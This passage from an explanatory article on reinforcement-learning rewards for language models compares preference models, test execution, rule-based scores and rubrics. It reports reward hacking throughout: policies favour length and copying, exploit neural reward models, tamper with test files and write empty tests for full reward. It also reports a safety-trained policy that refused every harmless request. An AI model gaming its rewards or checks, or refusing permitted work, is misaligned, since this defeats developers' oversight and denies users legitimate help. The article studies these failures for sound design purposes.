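| Fine-tuning on a broad set | 62.1% | 75.6% | 78.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, partly with preference rewards | 87.6% | 92.3% | 83.3% |

Rewards for correct answers and passing programs barely changed how much the judges liked the model's answers to general requests. The last stage, which added the preference rewards, raised both preference measures by at least 16 points. This seems to support learned rewards, though part of the gain may come from the reward resembling the test. For the helpfulness comparisons, DeepSeek's developers had another model, DeepSeek-V3, judge pairs of answers using ArenaHard's own prompt format. The policy may therefore have learned what such judges like as well as what users need.

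### What choices get wrong

A preference comparison records which answer was chosen, but not why. If the longer answer wins 70% of the comparisons, a reward model that measures only length will predict 70% of the choices correctly. Miao and colleagues list length among the features that reward models wrongly learn to favour. They also list polished style without substance and excessive caution as symptoms of reward hacking.

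DeepSeek's developers took several precautions against known biases. To guard against the length problem, they chose comparisons in which the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. They also queried the judge four times per pair, placed the answers in random order, and kept only pairs whose average score difference was above 1.

Ziegler and colleagues trained policies to summarise forum posts and news articles, using 60,000 human labels for each task. The policies learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for posts and 98% for articles. Labellers still preferred these copies to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of comparisons respectively, a bias that nobody expected.

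The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is a safe way to be accurate. When the team checked 30 summaries for each task, 26 and 29 of the copied ones were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But the team also suspected that some labellers just looked for copied sentences because this was a quick check. Agreement rates on the forum posts fit that suspicion. Labellers agreed with each other 46% of the time but with team members only 38% of the time, while team members agreed with each other 61% of the time. The reward model therefore learned preferences that differed somewhat from what the team wanted.

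Missing comparisons can do even more damage. In the safety study by Mu and colleagues, the first policy trained on human safety data refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The comparisons for harmless requests contained too few refusals ranked low, so the reward model never learned that refusing was wrong there. No single label caused the problem. The team discovered the gap only after training a policy, and had to repair the data before using the method as a baseline.

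### Cost, inspection and gaming

Human comparisons are expensive to collect, and the number of labels reported in a paper understates the cost. Ziegler and colleagues also paid for answers to quality-control questions and discarded the work of unreliable labellers. Using AI judges avoids paying labellers but requires computation. DeepSeek's 66,000 comparisons needed at least 264,000 judgements, and the resulting helpfulness model has the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, so every reward requires a pass through a very large network. A small sentiment classifier needs far less computation. Tests need no labels, but on a large software project they can take longer to run than a learned model takes to give a score.

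Learned rewards have an advantage when the policy's writing changes, because the developer can collect new preferences on the new text. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during some runs. In about two thirds of comparisons on summaries, the resulting policy beat one whose reward model had seen only the original model's outputs. Retraining made no difference on sentiment and vivid description. It made the software harder to build and debug, and poor labels often entered the data before anyone noticed. The team planned to collect labels in separate batches in future.

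A developer can see what a test leaves out by reading it, but finding what a preference model misses requires examples that expose its errors. Miao and colleagues try to make this easier by training the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. In the remaining internal representation, answers that exploit the reward tend to lie far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning, so a program can flag the outliers. The flags depend on GPT-4's judgement, because it decided which answers counted as exploitation in that analysis.

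DeepSeek's developers chose not to use learned rewards for mathematics, code and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons: policies learn to exploit neural reward models during long training, and retraining those models takes computing power and complicates the system. The developers did use learned rewards for general requests, because they had no reliable rule for judging writing, but they relied more on human-annotated examples for those requests and kept the reinforcement learning short.

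Models also game tests, sometimes by tampering with the files. But engineers can close a loophole in a test environment with routine work, and the fix stays in place as the policy changes. No comparable fix exists for a reward model that scores confident nonsense slightly too high, because training on more comparisons corrects only the kinds of nonsense they include. DeepSeek's choice therefore seems right for a property that a program can check, although it gives the policy no training signal for anything the program doesn't check.

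### An exact analyser and its imitation

In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model even though they had an exact scorer. Their method, RLSQM, teaches a model to write unit tests in C#. The scorer is a tool that parses the code and checks for good and bad practices. Among tests from the original model, OpenAI's Codex, 17% had invalid syntax, 31% contained no assertion (a line that checks a result), and 37% never called the method being tested.

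The tool gave each test −1 for invalid syntax, 0 for valid code without the desired property, and 1 for valid code with it. The team then trained a neural reward model to predict these numbers by minimising the squared error, and used its predictions as rewards to train the policy. Because the model learned from numbers instead of comparisons, its scores had a fixed zero point.

Steenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could have supplied the rewards directly, but they preferred a learned model because it could later include human feedback, combine several measures, and score fragments that the tool can't parse. Including human feedback is a real advantage, but the experiment didn't use it. Combining measures doesn't require a neural network, since the team added the tool's scores together before training the reward model on the total. Code that couldn't be parsed already had a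 score of −1. The reward model's weights did provide a starting point for PPO's critic, which the tool couldn't have done.

The policy improved a great deal by the tool's own measurements, so the imitation was evidently accurate enough for this purpose. The best version wrote valid syntax 99.6% of the time, included an assertion in 96.5% of tests and called the right method in 90.8%.

Training a reward model to imitate the tool's scores may also have made the reward less specific. A policy rewarded for calling the right method wrote more assertions than a policy rewarded for writing assertions. In the data, 34% of such calls occur inside an assertion, so the team suspects that the reward model learned to reward both. Rewarding all four main properties at once gave worse results on assertions and method calls than rewarding either one alone. But the study includes no policy trained directly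 on the tool's scores, so the imitation may not be the cause. Assertions and method calls also occur together in the policy's own output, so even an exact reward for one could encourage the other.

An exact score wouldn't have prevented gaming either. Without careful validation, some policies learned to write empty tests. An empty test is valid code and contains no complicated conditions, so it earns the full reward for avoiding them. None of the rewards measured whether a test passes or finds a bug.

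### Predicting a test result without running it

Imitating an exact scorer makes more sense when the scorer is slow. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge new unit tests from their text alone. It predicts whether the tests will run successfully, whether they will execute lines that the existing tests miss, and whether they will catch more mutants (bugs inserted on purpose). They ran the code to get the correct answers for about 22,000 examples in Java, Python and Go.

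The best model had an F1 score of 0.69 out of 1, averaged over the three predictions. On a separate set of projects with tests written by newer models, its F1 scores were mostly between 0.54 and 0.60. A version trained to predict the size of each improvement scored somewhat higher on that set, at 0.57 to 0.68. A bigger model in the study scored all the examples in under three hours, while building and running them took several days.

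Average results hide large errors. Bruches and colleagues count a test as useful if it runs and improves at least one of the two other measures. These were the results for tests written by GPT-5:

| Language | Useful when run | Predicted useful |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 67% | 41% |
| Java | 7% | 27% |
| Python | 19% | 28% |
| All | 36% | 33% |

The overall figures nearly match because the model underestimates the Go tests and overestimates the others. It would be a poor reward for Java because, even if it recognised every useful test, about three quarters of the tests it accepted would be useless, and training with it would produce more of them.

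The predictor might still serve as a filter that decides which tests are worth running. This would avoid 73% of the runs for GPT-5's Java tests, but for Go it would discard at least 26 of every 67 useful tests. Execution would then supply the reward, so the policy couldn't gain reward from a broken test that the predictor wrongly classified as working. Masud and colleagues recommend a similar division in their survey for cases where execution is resource-intensive, using less demanding scores to guide selection and execution to decide what passes. Bruches and colleagues have not yet tried their model in reinforcement learning, so how quickly a policy would learn to exploit it remains unknown.

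### Rules that a language model marks

Requirements that can be written down as rules fall between tests and preferences. A small program can check some of these rules, for example by counting the words in a reply that should have fewer than 100, or by measuring the share of words in the requested language, as DeepSeek's language reward does. Such checks have a fixed meaning and take almost no compute, but they enforce only the literal instruction, so a reply that stops mid-sentence after 99 words still passes the length check.

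Other rules can only be checked by reading the reply. Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's example safety policy into true-or-false statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a reply, and the system adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to an ordinary preference score for helpfulness. The weights depend on whether the request calls for a plain refusal, a sympathetic refusal or an answer.

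Since a preference score has no fixed scale, nobody can know in advance how large the weights should be. The team fitted them to about 6,700 prompts, each with four artificial replies whose correct order followed from the policy. For each pair, fitting reduces the loss

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)),

where R is the total reward. If the preference model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a brief refusal 0.5, the loss is 2.5, and the rules have to favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points to bring it to zero. Because there are only about 20 weights, fitting takes minutes on a laptop. The team needed human labels for just 518 replies, which they used to tune the instructions to the marking model.

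Members of the team then judged the trained policies without knowing which was which:

| Rewards | Avoided unsafe content | Didn't refuse harmless requests | F1 of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule scores | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance, although a developer who cannot accept any unsafe reply might still choose the human comparisons. The preference score also remained useful, since needless refusals became slightly more common when the team used only the rules for safety prompts.

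The method depends heavily on the model that marks the rules. On the labelled replies, the largest model judged 93.6% of statements correctly, the next largest 74.8% and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than chance. If errors were independent, the largest model would mark five statements without error 72% of the time, and the next largest 23%. Policies trained with the smaller marking models refused more harmless requests.

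In 2025 and 2026, developers extended this approach beyond safety with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model uses to score a reply, often written for a single prompt. For a question about a minor burn, a rubric might give 3 points for advising cool running water and 2 for explaining when to see a doctor, and subtract 2 for recommending butter. A developer can read and correct the rubric, which is a great advantage over a preference model. But a reply that recommends both water and butter, and explains when to see a doctor, still gets 3 of the 5 points. A policy can also gain points by listing as much advice as possible. And the rubric's author has to anticipate the mistakes, just as a programmer has to anticipate the need for a test for duplicates. Mu and colleagues prevent good statements from offsetting bad ones by grouping combinations of statements into classes, so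 that a reply with forbidden content counts as unacceptable regardless of its other qualities.

### One answer, scored in parts

Suppose a user submits the earlier function, which was meant to return the second-largest value in a list but keeps duplicates. The user asks why it returns 5 for [5, 5, 4] and wants a polite explanation in under 150 words, with a corrected version.

Tests should score the corrected code. They need to include lists with repeated values and negative numbers, and the policy's code must not be able to alter the tests. A small program can enforce the word limit.

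The explanation is harder to check. Masud and colleagues describe systems that reward descriptions of code for overlap with a reference text, which measures wording better than meaning. If the reference is "returns the second largest value", the false description "returns the second smallest value" gets a GLEU score of 0.50, while the correct description "gives the runner-up in the list" gets 0.06. A rubric marked by a capable language model suits this task better, provided that the model is also given the code and the result of running it. One item should require the real cause, that sorting leaves two copies of 5 at the end of the list. Otherwise, an explanation could avoid errors by being vague. When the explanation states what the function returns for some input, the system should run the function on that input and compare the results.

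A toxicity classifier is the ready-made scorer for politeness, but a rubric item on whether the reply belittles the user comes closer to what the designer means. The classifier would catch insults and miss condescending phrases like "as any beginner knows", and it might flag an innocent phrase about killing a process.

The remaining quality to score is clarity, or whether the explanation starts in the right place and suits someone who wrote this particular bug. No rule captures this well, so a preference reward model should score it, after training on comparisons between correct explanations of similar length. Its score should count only when the reply passes the other checks, as in Posterior-GRPO.

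The preference score's lack of a fixed zero point also matters when the designer combines it with the results of checks. One solution is to give 0 to any reply that fails a check, and otherwise 1 + σ(s − s₀), where s is the reply's preference score and s₀ is the score of a reference answer to the same question. If the reference answer scores 0.8, a wrong but pleasant reply with a preference score of 2.1 gets 0, a correct but clumsy one with 0.4 gets 1.40, and a correct and clear one with 1.2 gets 1.60. Clarity can then affect how correct replies rank, but a wrong reply gets 0 however clear it is, unless the tests or the marker have missed the mistake.
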